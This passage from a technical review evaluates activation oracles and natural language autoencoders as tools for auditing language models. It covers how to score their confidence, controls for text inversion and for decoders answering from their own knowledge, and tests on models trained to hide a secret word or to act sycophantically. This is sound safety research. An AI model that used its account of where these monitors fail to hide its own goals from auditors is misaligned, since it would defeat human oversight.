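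The researchers grade a free-text answer by the first of the twenty words that appears in it. They count an answer as wrong if it contains none of the words or is empty, as 14% of the Qwen3.6-27B oracle's answers were. This rule is fair to all the methods, but it uses the word list even for methods that supposedly don't need one. An auditor without a list would need another way to extract the answer from a sentence.

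### Five ways to get a confidence

- *Answer probability.* The oracle writes an answer, choosing the most likely token at each step. The researchers find the tokens that spell the answer word and multiply their probabilities.
- *Agreement.* This is the repeated sampling of the "blue" example. The most frequent word in twenty samples becomes the answer, and its share becomes the confidence.
- *Written number.* This is the stated confidence of the "blue" example. A follow-up message asks for a number from 0 to 100, which the researchers divide by 100.
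- *Scored labels.* The follow-up message instead asks for one of five labels, from "very low" to "very high". The researchers don't let the oracle write. They compute the probability it gives each label and rescale the five so that they sum to one. The confidence is the probability of "very high".
- *Forced choice.* The researchers put each of the twenty words in the answer's place and compute the probability that the oracle gives it. They divide each probability by the total for all twenty. The word with the largest share becomes the answer, and its share becomes the confidence.

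The table gives the range of results over the four oracles, with agreement at a sampling temperature of 1.0.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 22–43% | 0.037–0.255 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement | 22–43% | 0.057–0.177 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Written number | 22–43% | 0.562–0.783 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Scored labels | 22–43% | 0.069–0.425 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Forced choice | 53–65% | 0.078–0.131 | 0.92–0.96 |

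Forced choice had the best AUROC on all four oracles, and the written number had the worst. This ranking doesn't seem to depend on the choice of words. The researchers redrew the twenty words, the prompts and the questions at random 1,000 times, and forced choice kept its lead over answer probability and agreement in at least 98% of the draws.

The calibration errors are less consistent. Answer probability has the lowest ECE in the table, 0.037 on Gemma-2-9B, but its AUROC there is only 0.67, and its ECE rises to 0.255 on Qwen3-8B. Scored labels are very well calibrated on Qwen3.6-27B and badly calibrated on Qwen3-8B. Someone with a new oracle can't tell in advance how well calibrated a method will be, so Torrielli and colleagues compare the methods by their highest ECE on any oracle. Forced choice (0.131) and agreement (0.177) are clearly lower than the rest.

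They also tried three scores based on how an oracle works. One varies the strength of the inserted activation in five steps and counts how often the answer stays the same. It separated right from wrong answers fairly well on Qwen3-8B (AUROC 0.76) but did no better than chance on Gemma-2-9B. None of the three was as well calibrated as agreement, so the standard methods for language models remain the better choice for oracles.

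### Why a list of candidates helps so much

Forced choice more than doubled accuracy on Qwen3.6-27B, from 23% to 53%, and on Gemma-2-9B, from 22% to 59%. The oracle receives the same activations either way, so the gain must come from how the researchers read its output.

When a free-text answer was wrong, it named none of the twenty words in 98% to 100% of cases. The oracle had instead written "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing. On the same samples, forced choice gave the correct word 32% to 48% of the time.

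Torrielli and colleagues explain this by *surface form competition*, a term from Holtzman and colleagues (2021). An oracle divides its probability among all the strings it could write, so any probability on generic strings leaves less for the correct answer. Suppose it gives "secret" 50%, "password" 30%, "leaf" 8%, the other nineteen candidates 2% in total, and all remaining strings 10%. In free text, it is most likely to write "secret". Forced choice compares only the twenty candidates, which have 10% in total. "Leaf" has 8% out of that 10%, so the answer becomes "leaf" with 80% confidence.

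As with conformal sets, that 80% is valid only if the secret is on the list. Every list in the experiment contained the true word, so the high AUROC doesn't measure how well forced choice works when the list omits it. An auditor could record the share of probability that fell on the list, 10% here, and treat a low share as a warning sign. It would be a weak sign, because these oracles often give "secret" a higher probability even when the right word is available.

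The results also show that an oracle can have information that doesn't appear in its sampled answers. In 44% to 64% of cases, none of the twenty answers named the secret. Forced choice still identified it in 23% to 30% of those cases, well above the 5% expected from guessing. If twenty answers don't mention a hidden objective, that is therefore poor evidence that the oracle hasn't detected it.

An auditor who has a complete list can use the forced-choice confidence to decide which answers to act on. If we keep only the half of the answers with the highest confidence, at least nine in ten are correct on every oracle.

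An earlier, much smaller test had pointed the same way. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026), a blog post that preceded their workshop paper, Jakkli and colleagues gave a Qwen3-32B oracle four possible reasons why the target was about to revise its reasoning. The oracle chose correctly on 66% of 15 questions, while a language model that saw only the text of the same tokens scored 47%. The difference is only three questions, ten against seven, so the test shows little without the later results.

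For some audit questions, all the possible answers are known in advance. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* poses the evaluation-or-deployment question, which has only two, to the oracle using activations from three depths of the target, both with and without an instruction to answer in one of the two words. Forced choice suits this kind of question well, but calibration still cannot be checked because there is no answer key for the model's belief.

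### Agreement when the answer is free text

Without a list, agreement was the most reliable method, but its reliability depends on the sampling temperature. At a low temperature, the oracle gives nearly the same answer every time, so agreement is close to 100% whether the answer is right or wrong. Torrielli and colleagues measured an ECE between 0.33 and 0.61 at a temperature of 0.3. Higher temperatures make the answers vary more, which lowers agreement towards the actual accuracy.

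The temperature with the lowest ECE was 1.0 for Qwen3-8B, 1.3 for Gemma-3-27B, 1.75 for Gemma-2-9B and 2.0 for Qwen3.6-27B. The best temperature can't be predicted from accuracy alone, so the researchers propose choosing it with a few labelled words. The auditor measures accuracy and average agreement on those words at several temperatures and picks the temperature where the two are closest. For example, if the oracle is right 40% of the time and its average agreement is 70% at a temperature of 0.5 and 42% at 1.0, the auditor picks 1.0.

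Choosing the temperature on five labelled words was enough to get near the lowest ECE on the remaining words. The benefit depends on how bad the default was. On Gemma-3-27B, the rule reduced the ECE only from 0.135 to 0.124. On Qwen3-8B, the default of 1.0 was already the best choice, and the rule gave an average ECE of 0.075, compared with 0.057 for the default over all twenty words. With only five words, an auditor can choose a worse temperature than the default.

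Tuning for calibration can also reduce accuracy and make confidence scores worse at ranking answers. On Qwen3.6-27B, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2.0 cut the ECE from 0.327 to 0.077, but AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.77 and accuracy from 23% to 17%. The higher temperature is better for reading the confidence as a probability, while the lower one is better for choosing the most confident answers to check by hand, because only their order matters for that.

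Ten samples gave most of the benefit of twenty. On Qwen3-8B, the ECE was 0.240 with three samples, 0.069 with ten and 0.057 with twenty.

With more labels, answer probability becomes an alternative to agreement that needs one generation instead of twenty. Before rescaling, it tends to be too low on the two Qwen oracles because it covers only one of the many ways to write the same answer. A fitted curve can correct this. Torrielli and colleagues conclude that rescaled answer probability is about as good as agreement. When they fitted the curve on a random half of the samples, the ECE was 0.03 or less on every oracle.

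The split by word is the better test, for the reason given in the previous section, and its results are mixed. With Platt scaling fitted on ten words and tested on the other ten, answer probability had an ECE of 0.03 on Qwen3.6-27B and 0.04 on Gemma-3-27B, but 0.10 on Gemma-2-9B and 0.13 on Qwen3-8B. On the same ten test words, the Qwen3-8B oracle's agreement had an ECE of 0.06 without any labels. These figures come from one random division of the words, and another could change them considerably. I still expect an auditor with only ten labelled words to gain little from Platt scaling on an oracle like Qwen3-8B's.

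### Why the written number fails

On Gemma-2-9B, the oracle gave a confidence score of 100 for almost every sample and was right 21.7% of the time, so its ECE of 0.783 equals its error rate. On Qwen3.6-27B, the AUROC was 0.40, which is below chance, so wrong answers tended to get higher confidence scores than right ones.

The scored labels come from almost the same question, yet they carry a useful signal on all four oracles. "Very high" is the most likely label on nearly every sample, so an oracle that wrote out its choice would almost always write that. But the probability of the label varies. It might be 90% for one answer and 55% for another, and this difference is lost when the oracle has to give a single label or number. Torrielli and colleagues attribute the uniformly high numbers to a tendency of chat models that persists in the oracle whatever activation it receives.

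Research on ordinary language models supports this. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a linear probe on a model's hidden states detected faulty reasoning with an AUROC of 0.95, while the model's stated confidence was uninformative. The probe already reached 0.79 at the first reasoning step, before any error appeared in the text. A similar probe on the oracle's hidden states would be an obvious sixth method to try, though it would need labelled answers.

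In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained one linear probe to predict how often a model answers a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it states. Both probes worked, but their directions in the activations were nearly unrelated. The cosine similarity between them stayed below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation.

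Miao and Ungar's results also depended on how they asked for the model's confidence. When the model rated its confidence without solving the problem, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were weakly aligned, with a cosine of up to 0.26. When it solved the problem and rated itself in the same response, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, so the two directions partly opposed each other. An oracle that rates an answer it has just given is closer to the second case, which might explain the below-chance result on Qwen3.6-27B. This is a guess, because Miao and Ungar studied ordinary models with no inserted activations.

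They also found that instruction tuning raises stated confidence. The instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B stated an average confidence of about 88%, while the base versions stayed below 70% on every dataset. Activation oracles start from instruction-tuned chat models, so the same effect may apply to them.

The written number may measure something other than correctness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence. Later, each model was shown its answer again and chose whether to send it to a user or reply "I don't know". The model hadn't been told about this choice when it gave the rating.

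Written confidence scores predicted the later choice better than they predicted correctness, with a median difference of 0.20 in AUROC. For calibrated answer probabilities, the median difference was only 0.02. The calibrated probabilities also separated correct from incorrect answers better, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for the written scores. Kumaran concludes that written confidence scores mainly reflect how ready a model is to stand by its answer.

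If this applies to oracles, a constant "100" would be unsurprising, because they were never trained to express doubt. Kumaran didn't test oracles, but all of these explanations lead to the same practical advice, which is to read the probabilities or sample repeatedly and ignore the stated number.

### Agreement as a rule for abstaining

An auditor can turn agreement into an abstention rule by showing an answer only when enough of the samples give it. Bauer and colleagues tried this on the secret-word task, where a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. They took ten samples per item and kept only the items where at least eight agreed. This kept 19.4% of the items, and 94.3% of those were correct.

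The rule looks less impressive once we count what it withholds. Per 100 items, the figures work out roughly as follows:

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | 18.3 | 1.1 | 19.4 |
| Withheld | 28.3 | 52.3 | 80.6 |
| All items | 46.6 | 53.4 | 100 |

The rule removes nearly all the wrong answers, but also about 28 of the 47 correct ones. The count is approximate because it assumes that the most common of ten answers is right as often as a single answer.

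Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the penalties for wrong claims and abstentions. With the earlier penalties of 10 for a wrong claim and 1 for abstaining, the total penalty per 100 items would be 534 for showing every answer, about 92 for the agreement rule and 100 for always abstaining. The rule is therefore far better than trusting every answer, but only slightly better than not using the oracle. If the penalty for a wrong claim is 3, the totals are 160, 84 and 100, and the rule has a clearer advantage over always abstaining. A lower agreement threshold would show more answers with lower precision, which might suit an auditor with this smaller penalty even better.

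As the previous section noted, an oracle's answers might agree only because they repeat a word copied from the prompt. Torrielli and colleagues tested this by comparing correct answers only with copied wrong ones, such as "secret" and "password". Both agreement and answer probability were usually lower for the copied words than for the correct answers. The problem is real, but agreement is still useful as a filter on this task.

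### The sycophancy dispute

Whether an oracle appears to work at all can also depend on how researchers read its output. The clearest case concerns *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to give the answer the user seems to want.

Jakkli and colleagues used Scruples, a dataset of everyday moral dilemmas with two possible answers. They looked for prompts where a hint about the user's preference reliably changed Qwen3-32B's answer from A to B. The written reasoning then defended B without mentioning the hint. They took ten prompts with a hint and ten without, and asked the oracle questions such as "Is this answer influenced by the user?"

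At most positions the oracle could barely tell the two groups apart. Given activations from the model's whole response, it reached an AUROC of 0.60. A probe trained on the same activations reached 0.77, but the researchers scored it on its own training examples, so that figure may overstate how much the activations reveal. The post's summary gives the oracle about 0.55 for sycophancy, but the body uses that figure for a different test, where the oracle had to predict whether the model was about to answer A or B.

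Bauer and colleagues argue that such results are largely a calibration artefact. They found that Qwen-based oracles often answer "No" whatever the question. On their own sycophancy task, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, which is chance, but its AUROC was 0.83 when they ranked responses by the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No".

Both can be true if, for example, "Yes" scores 1 point below "No" on every sycophantic response and 3 points below it on every honest one. The oracle then answers "No" every time and is right half the time. But the gap separates the two kinds of response perfectly, so moving the threshold from 0 to −2 would make every answer correct.

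This doesn't settle the dispute, because the two experiments differ. Both draw on Scruples, but Jakkli and colleagues tested the oracle for Qwen3-32B, while Bauer and colleagues name Qwen3-8B in describing their experiments. The two groups also built their response sets separately.

More importantly, Jakkli and colleagues had already reported an AUROC. If they computed it from the scores for "Yes" and "No", a constant preference for "No" could not have lowered it, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If they computed it from the written answers, with "Yes" as 1 and "No" as 0, an oracle that always answered "No" would get exactly 0.5. They don't specify in the post which method they used, so it's unclear whether the explanation applies to their result.

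The small sample is another reason for caution. With ten cases in each group and one independent score per case, an AUROC of 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.13, so the result is compatible with an oracle that performs at chance (0.50) and, barely, with one that scores 0.83.

Bauer and colleagues show that accuracy at a fixed threshold can miss a strong signal in a yes-or-no answer. Checking whether Jakkli and colleagues missed one would require running the Qwen3-32B oracle on the original responses and ranking them by the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No". Even a high AUROC would not show whether the oracle was reading the model's motives or recovering the model's written reasoning.

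### One task, one recipe and twenty words

The best-calibrated scores in these experiments are calibrated on average over twenty words, but the oracles' accuracy varies widely between words. With agreement at a temperature of 1.0, the Qwen3-8B oracle found "moon" 83% of the time and "rock" 12% of the time. The Gemma-3-27B oracle found "rock" in 59% of samples, so the word isn't hard in general. The Gemma-2-9B oracle never found "song" or "wave", so any confidence above zero was too high for those two target models.

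Torrielli and colleagues also repeated the analysis with fewer words. On Qwen3-8B, agreement had an ECE of 0.057 with all twenty words but 0.213 with only "snow" and "ship", which this oracle reads unusually well. An auditor normally examines one model with one unknown secret, which is closer to the two-word test.

Accuracy also depends on which activations the oracle gets. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* uses the same game, with five words, and the same base model, Qwen3-8B. Its standard oracle named the secret in 94% of cases for the targets trained most heavily to give hints, compared with about 41% for free-text answers in the experiment by Torrielli and colleagues. One likely reason is that the oracle in the Torrielli experiment read the end of the prompt, while the other read the target's whole response, which often contained a hint. A calibration curve fitted in one experiment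 would be badly wrong in the other.

All four oracles in the comparison follow the training recipe of Karvonen and colleagues, and confidence can stop predicting correctness when the training changes. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* kept the recipe but trained oracles on activations from a model that was already hiding a word. Such an oracle's success rate on that word fell to 35%, while oracles trained on models with other secrets still reached 71%.

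A probe on the oracle's own hidden states could still identify the word far more often than chance, but the oracle had learned not to output it and often gave most of its probability to a wrong word. Answer probability and agreement would both be misleading in that case, since they measure how concentrated the oracle's output is. Forced choice might also fail, because it relies on the same output probabilities.

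In the most common audit setting, which is also the hardest, nobody can list the possible secrets and there are no labelled examples. Torrielli and colleagues argue that ranking answers well then matters more than having calibrated probabilities, because the auditor will check the most confident answers by hand. Answer probability and agreement can both rank answers without labels, but how well they do so varies by oracle. They rank a correct answer above a wrong one about nine times in ten on Gemma-3-27B, but only about seven times in ten on Gemma-2-9B. Without labels, an auditor can't measure how reliable the ranking is for their own oracle.

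## Control experiments: does the answer come from the activations?

A confidence score estimates how likely an answer is to be right, but it doesn't show how the decoder arrived at it. A decoder can be right without revealing anything an auditor couldn't have learned from the transcript. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli and colleagues describe two ways this can happen.

An oracle can produce a plausible answer by text inversion, which means recovering the target's text from its activations. For example, if the target has just written "modular arithmetic" and is about to revise its reasoning, an oracle that answers "the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic" may only have recovered those words and guessed the rest, as any reader of the transcript might. An oracle can also answer from information in its own weights. One built from Qwen already has information about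 what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989, so it can describe what a Qwen model is withholding about that event without reading the activations.

The confidence scores in the previous section can't separate these cases from a true reading. Answer probability and agreement are high whenever the oracle's output is concentrated on one answer, whether because of a clear internal signal, an easily recovered word or a well-known fact. Calibration doesn't help either, because the answer can be correct in all three cases. Torrielli and colleagues measured calibration on the secret-word task, which blocks both shortcuts. On other questions, an oracle that uses a shortcut can look well calibrated until it is tested on a target whose internal state differs from what the text or general knowledge suggests, which is the kind of target auditors most want to find.

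Comparing the probability an oracle gives an answer with and without the activations is more informative than the first probability alone. Suppose it gives an answer 80% with the activations. If it still gives that answer 78% without them, the activations contributed almost nothing, whereas a drop to 5% would mean they contributed nearly everything. Most control experiments are versions of this comparison.

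### Tests that a text-only model can pass

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, call information *privileged* if you can get it by inspecting a model's internals but not from outside, for example by prompting. They first checked whether the usual tests of decoders require privileged information. In one test, the target model processes a text about a country, and the decoder has to name the country's currency.

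One experiment compared a decoder trained using LatentQA with an ordinary copy of the same model, which received the text and the question but no activations. With Llama-3.1-8B, both averaged 64% over six tasks. With Ministral-8B, the text-only model did better, at 68% against 61%. A high score on these tasks is therefore no evidence that a decoder reads anything from the activations beyond what is in the input text.

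Li and colleagues then tested whether text inversion is feasible by training a model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its layer 15 activations. With activations from every token position, the reconstructions were nearly word for word. With a single activation, they kept the sentence structure but lost details. For example, a release date of May 2, 2003 became September 23.

An ordinary Llama model that saw only the full-position reconstructions named the right currency 82% of the time, compared with 79% for the decoder. It named an athlete's sport correctly 76% of the time, compared with 83% for the decoder at the same layer. A decoder could therefore answer by inversion, though these results don't show that it does. An auditor could make inversion harder by supplying fewer positions, but Bauer and colleagues found that oracles then invent more details.

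NLAs can take a similar shortcut, because quoting the source text helps the reconstructor. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained an NLA that receives activations from twelve consecutive positions. Its descriptions repeated 11.2 consecutive tokens of the source text on average, compared with 2.8 for a standard NLA. A reconstructor that received only the last twelve tokens of the text instead of a description explained 64% of the variance in the activations, while the full NLA explained about 80%. Much of a good reconstruction score can therefore come from copying.

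### A target that knows what the decoder does not

To separate the target's knowledge from the decoder's, Li and colleagues taught the target facts that the decoder had never seen. They invented people with six attributes each, such as a country, a favourite food and a favourite sport, and fine-tuned the target on biographies of these people and interviews with them. They made three versions of the data, one with attributes that fit the name, one with attributes shuffled between people, and one with fantasy words for both names and attributes. The table gives the accuracy on the person's country for Llama.

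| Facts taught to the target | Example | LatentQA decoder | Text-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Mohammad Aziz, Pakistan | 72% | 36% |
| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz, France | 3% | 2% |
| Fantasy | Gravos Brixuna, Veloria | 0% | 0% |

The decoder did well only when it could guess the country from the name. When the target had learned shuffled facts, the decoder's answers matched the original, plausible attributes better than the ones the target had learned. On the fantasy data, it scored zero on all six attributes, although the researchers had confirmed that the target had learned them.

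Li and colleagues did not measure the decoder's confidence here, but the example shows why it would be misleading. A decoder that infers "Pakistan" from the name would presumably be about equally confident for both targets, but it would be right about only one.

They also tested the reverse mismatch, with a decoder that had learned fantasy facts and a target that had not. A decoder that reported only the target's knowledge should have scored zero, but this one scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the attribute, with an average of 27%. It did no better when the target had learned the facts too, averaging 24%.

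The facts may hardly have been present in the activations that the decoder received. A target model can have learned a person's favourite food without computing it at those layers and tokens. A linear probe on the target's activations, tested on people it hadn't been trained on, was right only 18% to 38% of the time, with up to ten possible values per attribute. If the information was that faint, the decoder's failure to recover it is less surprising, but the decoder should still have declined to answer instead of answering from its own knowledge.

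To reduce the knowledge that the decoder shares with the target, Li and colleagues tried a decoder from another model family. When they used a Ministral decoder for Llama activations, accuracy on the currency task fell from 79% to zero. They don't claim that decoding across model families is impossible, since better training might help.

### Vague answers

Jakkli and colleagues tested the released oracle for Qwen3-32B on reasoning problems in mathematics, physics and logic. Across 77 queries on 33 reasoning traces, a language model judge classed 49.4% of the oracle's responses as generic. A typical generic response was that Qwen3-32B was uncertain about its calculations, which is true of many attempts at a maths problem.

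Vague answers make both calibration and control experiments less informative. An oracle that makes only safe claims can be well calibrated, and a generic claim stays true even with swapped activations. The oracle's more specific answers were often wrong. On a problem about arranging plates in a circle, it described arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". On one about ice cubes in a frying pan, it mentioned fish in a pond and eggs laid by hens.

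Some of the questions gave the oracle the option to decline, for example "Is the model uncertain about something? If yes, what? If no, say not sure". The oracle still did not abstain reliably and often gave a generic answer. The wording may have contributed, because it uses "not sure" to mean "no" and leaves no separate way to report that the activation is unreadable. Bauer and colleagues later made the answers less vague by changing the training data and the layers that the oracle reads.

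### The same words in a different context

Jakkli and colleagues built a more direct test from 25 pairs of problems. In each pair, one version was complete and the other left out something the model needed. For example, one complete problem gave the length and width of a swimming pool, while its incomplete version gave only the pool's floor area. They found 54 neutral phrases in the model's reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", which gave no hint of whether anything was missing. They asked the oracle about the activations on these phrases in three conditions.

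| Condition | Problem | Phrase | Oracle reports missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Complete | Written by the model | 59% |
| B | Incomplete | Written by the model | 78% |
| C | Incomplete | Copied from condition A | 57% |

In the comparison between A and B, the oracle reported missing information more often when some was missing, but the phrases also differed between those conditions. Copying the phrases from A into the incomplete problem removed the difference in reports. A and C have identical tokens but different model states, and the oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases. The percentages correspond to 32 and 31 cases, so the one answer that changed went in the wrong direction. The oracle never named the missing fact.

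This is good evidence that the oracle's answers followed the visible phrase, but weaker evidence that the oracle missed something it could have read. The model may not represent a missing width while it writes "That means we only need to", especially when someone else has chosen the words. A probe that separated A from C using the same activations would show that the information was there.

The researchers also tested whether the oracle could identify why a model was about to revise its reasoning. They took cases where the oracle had given the right reason and changed an earlier step so that the model would revise for a different reason, but kept the words identical at the point where the oracle read the activations. In one trace, the model used an algebraic identity to check that 17 × 23 = 391, and in the edited version it checked the last digit. The oracle's explanation changed with the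 edit, from algebraic identities to uncertainty beyond the last digit.

The oracle updated its answer correctly on 8 of 15 edited traces, did not update on 5, and changed to a wrong reason on 2. In all 8 successes, the new answer repeated a keyword from just before the point where the activations were read. In the example, the edited text had just mentioned the "units digit". These successes count against the idea that the oracle was answering from its own knowledge, because only its activation input had changed. But text inversion would produce the same results, since activations carry traces of earlier words.

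The larger experiment behind this test covered 2,300 points where the model revised its reasoning. About 10% of the oracle's answers were graded as both correct and specific. Removing the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text left about 5%.

Bauer and colleagues argue that such tests give the oracle too few activations. On a similar task with Qwen3-8B, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 from the last activation alone and 2.10 from the last fifty. The second score was higher than that of an ordinary Qwen3-8B given the full text. This is a useful correction, although 2.10 is still a modest score.

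The comparison is also uneven, because the oracle was trained to answer such questions and the ordinary model was not. Bauer and colleagues trained a text-only model on the same objective as the oracle and found similar performance, but they were too unsure of that early run to offer it as strong evidence. If the result held up, an oracle might still help to locate information or to audit a different model, but it would add little as a monitor for a model whose text is available.

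### An oracle with no activations

Asking the oracle the same question without inserting any activations tests whether it can answer from its own knowledge. Jakkli and colleagues ran this test on three topics that Qwen models censor. The table shows how often each system detected censorship.

| Topic | Oracle with activations | Oracle without activations | Ordinary Qwen with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
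| Falun Gong | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Tiananmen | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Uyghurs | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The oracle did at least as well without activations on every topic. The numbers are far too small to show that activations hurt, but they are no evidence that the activations produced the successes. The researchers suspect that training the oracle to answer questions about hidden information partly undid the censorship it inherited from Qwen. An auditor who saw only the first column might have concluded that the oracle had extracted suppressed knowledge from the target.

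Giving the same answer for every input is also a sign of trouble. When asked to predict the result of an arithmetic problem just before the model wrote it, the oracle kept producing "10" and "12", even when the true answer was 138 or −8369. The researchers didn't check whether the correct number ranked high among the oracle's less likely answers. The oracle's sycophancy result is also disputed, as the previous section showed.

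### Evidence that oracles do read activations

Some results are hard to explain by either shortcut, but a shortcut could explain the oracle's lead in the multiple-choice test from the previous section (66%, against 47% for a text-only model). The text-only model saw only the tokens at the point of the reading, such as ". Wait", while the activations could carry words from much earlier.

The steering experiment of Jakkli and colleagues gives stronger evidence that the answers come from the activations. They added a vector for the concept "pirate" to the target's activations at various strengths. At 0.15, the target's reply was nearly identical to its normal one, and a language model that read the reply found nothing unusual, but the oracle's answers mentioned "the mysteries of the sea" and described the behaviour as cheerful and mischievous. At 0.5, the target talked like a pirate, so the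 steering was obvious from the text. At 1.0, the target's text collapsed and the oracle returned empty answers. The experiment covers only one concept, but text inversion can't easily explain why the oracle mentioned the sea when the target's reply didn't.

The cleanest way to rule out text inversion is to change the target model while keeping every word the same. For a fixed target model, the whole preceding text determines the activation (apart from small numerical differences), so the activation can change only if the text does. The edited traces therefore could not rule out text inversion. A test in the benchmark of Bauer and colleagues has the same limit. It takes the same tokens from different earlier contexts and checks whether the oracle's answers differ, but an oracle can pass by recovering words from the earlier context.

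*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* does change the target. It gives targets with five different secret words the same request for a hint and the same fixed replies, such as "I understand." An oracle that recovered only the text could not tell them apart, and would be right 20% of the time on average. For targets trained on an equal mix of hint-giving and ordinary chat, the standard oracle named the right word in an average of 78% of judged samples, ranging from 60% to 96% depending on the word. It never named the word when the same targets answered unrelated questions, such as sums, so it was not simply producing these words whenever it was asked for a secret.

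The same experiment shows why probes also need controls. A linear probe identified the secret word with at least 98% accuracy from activations on unrelated questions. But the training and test examples came from the same fine-tuned models, so the probe could have learned to recognize each model without detecting its secret word.

NLAs pass a similar test. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) ran the released NLAs, without retraining them, on three copies of each of four base models, one for each of the secret words "moon", "ship" and "snow". At positions where a model's three copies had processed the same text, the description of a copy's activations named that copy's word 12% to 25% of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time.

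These successes are compatible with the failures Li and colleagues reported. Training a model to hint constantly at one word may leave a strong, persistent trace in its activations, while a fact about one of many invented people matters only when that person comes up. Jakkli and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning a test model may work much like steering, by adding a constant vector to the activations. If so, success on the secret-word task shows that oracles can detect strong, persistent signals, but it is weaker evidence that they can detect a passing thought in an unmodified model.

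### Planted signals

In laboratory work, a positive control is a sample known to contain the substance being tested for. If the test fails to detect the substance in that sample, its other negative results are weak evidence that the substance is absent. An auditor can test a decoder the same way by adding a known concept to the activations and checking whether the decoder reports it.

Bazzani and Mossing did this for NLAs on Qwen3-8B with an initial list of 58 concepts:

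1. For each concept, they had a language model write 64 pairs of contrasting passages, and used the activations on these to compute a direction $v$ of length one.
2. They checked that adding the direction made Qwen talk about the concept. It failed for "xylophones", so they dropped that concept.
3. They ran Qwen on 48 ordinary web documents and changed the activation $h$ at layer 12, at every position, to $h + \alpha m v$. Here $m$ is the median length of an activation at that layer and $\alpha$ sets the strength.
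4. They let the remaining layers run and had the NLA describe the resulting activations.
5. A language model judged whether each description was noticeably about the concept. The score is the share of descriptions that were.

The second step matters because missing a signal that has no effect on the target shouldn't count against a decoder. At the standard strength, $\alpha = 1$, the added vector is as long as a typical activation, so the signal is strong. Testing at lower strengths shows where detection begins to fail.

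The planted concept appeared more reliably in the standard NLA's output when it read layers 12 and 18 than when it read layer 24, the layer it was trained on. A concept that is missing from an NLA's output at its usual layer may therefore still be readable at another.

Bazzani and Mossing also found that briefly training the NLA against false claims made it less sensitive to planted concepts, probably because the training checked claims against the source text and its probable continuations. A planted concept appears in neither, so the NLA may have learned to leave out anything unrelated to the text. If so, a decoder can become more accurate about the text while getting worse at reporting concepts that aren't in it. Developers who measure only the accuracy of claims about the text would miss this loss.

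### The controls a reading should pass

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* recommends runs without activations and tasks that control for text inversion as standard checks. Together with the other experiments, these make five controls.

| Control | Procedure | What passing rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| No activations | Ask the same question with nothing inserted | The answer comes from the question and the decoder's own knowledge alone | Text inversion |
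| Swapped activations | Insert activations from an unrelated prompt or another target | The decoder gives this answer to almost any input | Text inversion |
| Text-only baseline | Give the full text to a comparable model | That model could have answered from the transcript | A stronger reader could have done so |
| Same text, different state | Keep every word and change the target | Text inversion | The target doesn't use the information |
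| Planted signal | Add a known concept and ask about it | The decoder is blind to signals of that kind and strength | It misses weaker or more complex ones |

Oracles always receive activations in training, so running one without them may produce odd answers. Swapped activations avoid this problem and also give a false-positive rate for each possible answer.

A decoder can often mention a word that is not the model's secret. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a natural language autoencoder to describe the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's. In 40% of the readings from Qwen2.5-7B models with secrets other than "book", at least one of the four samples contained "book". A mention of "book" is therefore weak evidence that it is the secret. Most other words rarely appeared by mistake.

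The same method can check the judge that grades a decoder's answers. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) studies models trained to have quirks and applies the judge for each type of quirk to models with other types. The rate at which the judge finds a quirk in models that weren't trained to have it is the *noise floor*, and only scores above it count as detection.

The text-only baseline depends heavily on which model reads the text. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to infer a writer's age group, native language or historical period. Qwen was more accurate with NLA descriptions than with the original text under almost every wording of the question, so the descriptions contained something that it couldn't report from the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate than Qwen when both had only the text. An auditor with access to Opus would have needed the NLA much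 less, at least for these questions.

Auditors often have the model from before fine-tuning, so they can keep the text fixed and change only the target model. They run one transcript through both versions and ask the decoder the same question about each. If the decoder reports a hidden objective in both, fine-tuning did not introduce it, and the report may well come from the decoder's own bias. If it reports the objective only in the fine-tuned version, text inversion can't explain the difference, and the auditor has a specific claim to test by other means.

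## Checking the individual claims of a written explanation

The controls in the previous section test whether a decoder's answer depends on the activation. They suit one-word or yes-or-no answers, but an NLA writes a few short paragraphs that may contain ten separate claims. The text as a whole can depend on the activation even if most of those claims are false. The NLA supplies only one score for the whole text, which measures how well the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from it. Users therefore need to know what a good score implies about any single claim.

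### What the reconstruction score measures

Let $h$ be an activation scaled to length one, $z$ the description that the verbalizer writes for it, and $\text{AR}(z)$ the vector that the reconstructor outputs after reading $z$. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train both models to minimize the average squared distance between the two vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2.$$

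They report the result as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE), where $\bar h$ is the mean activation:

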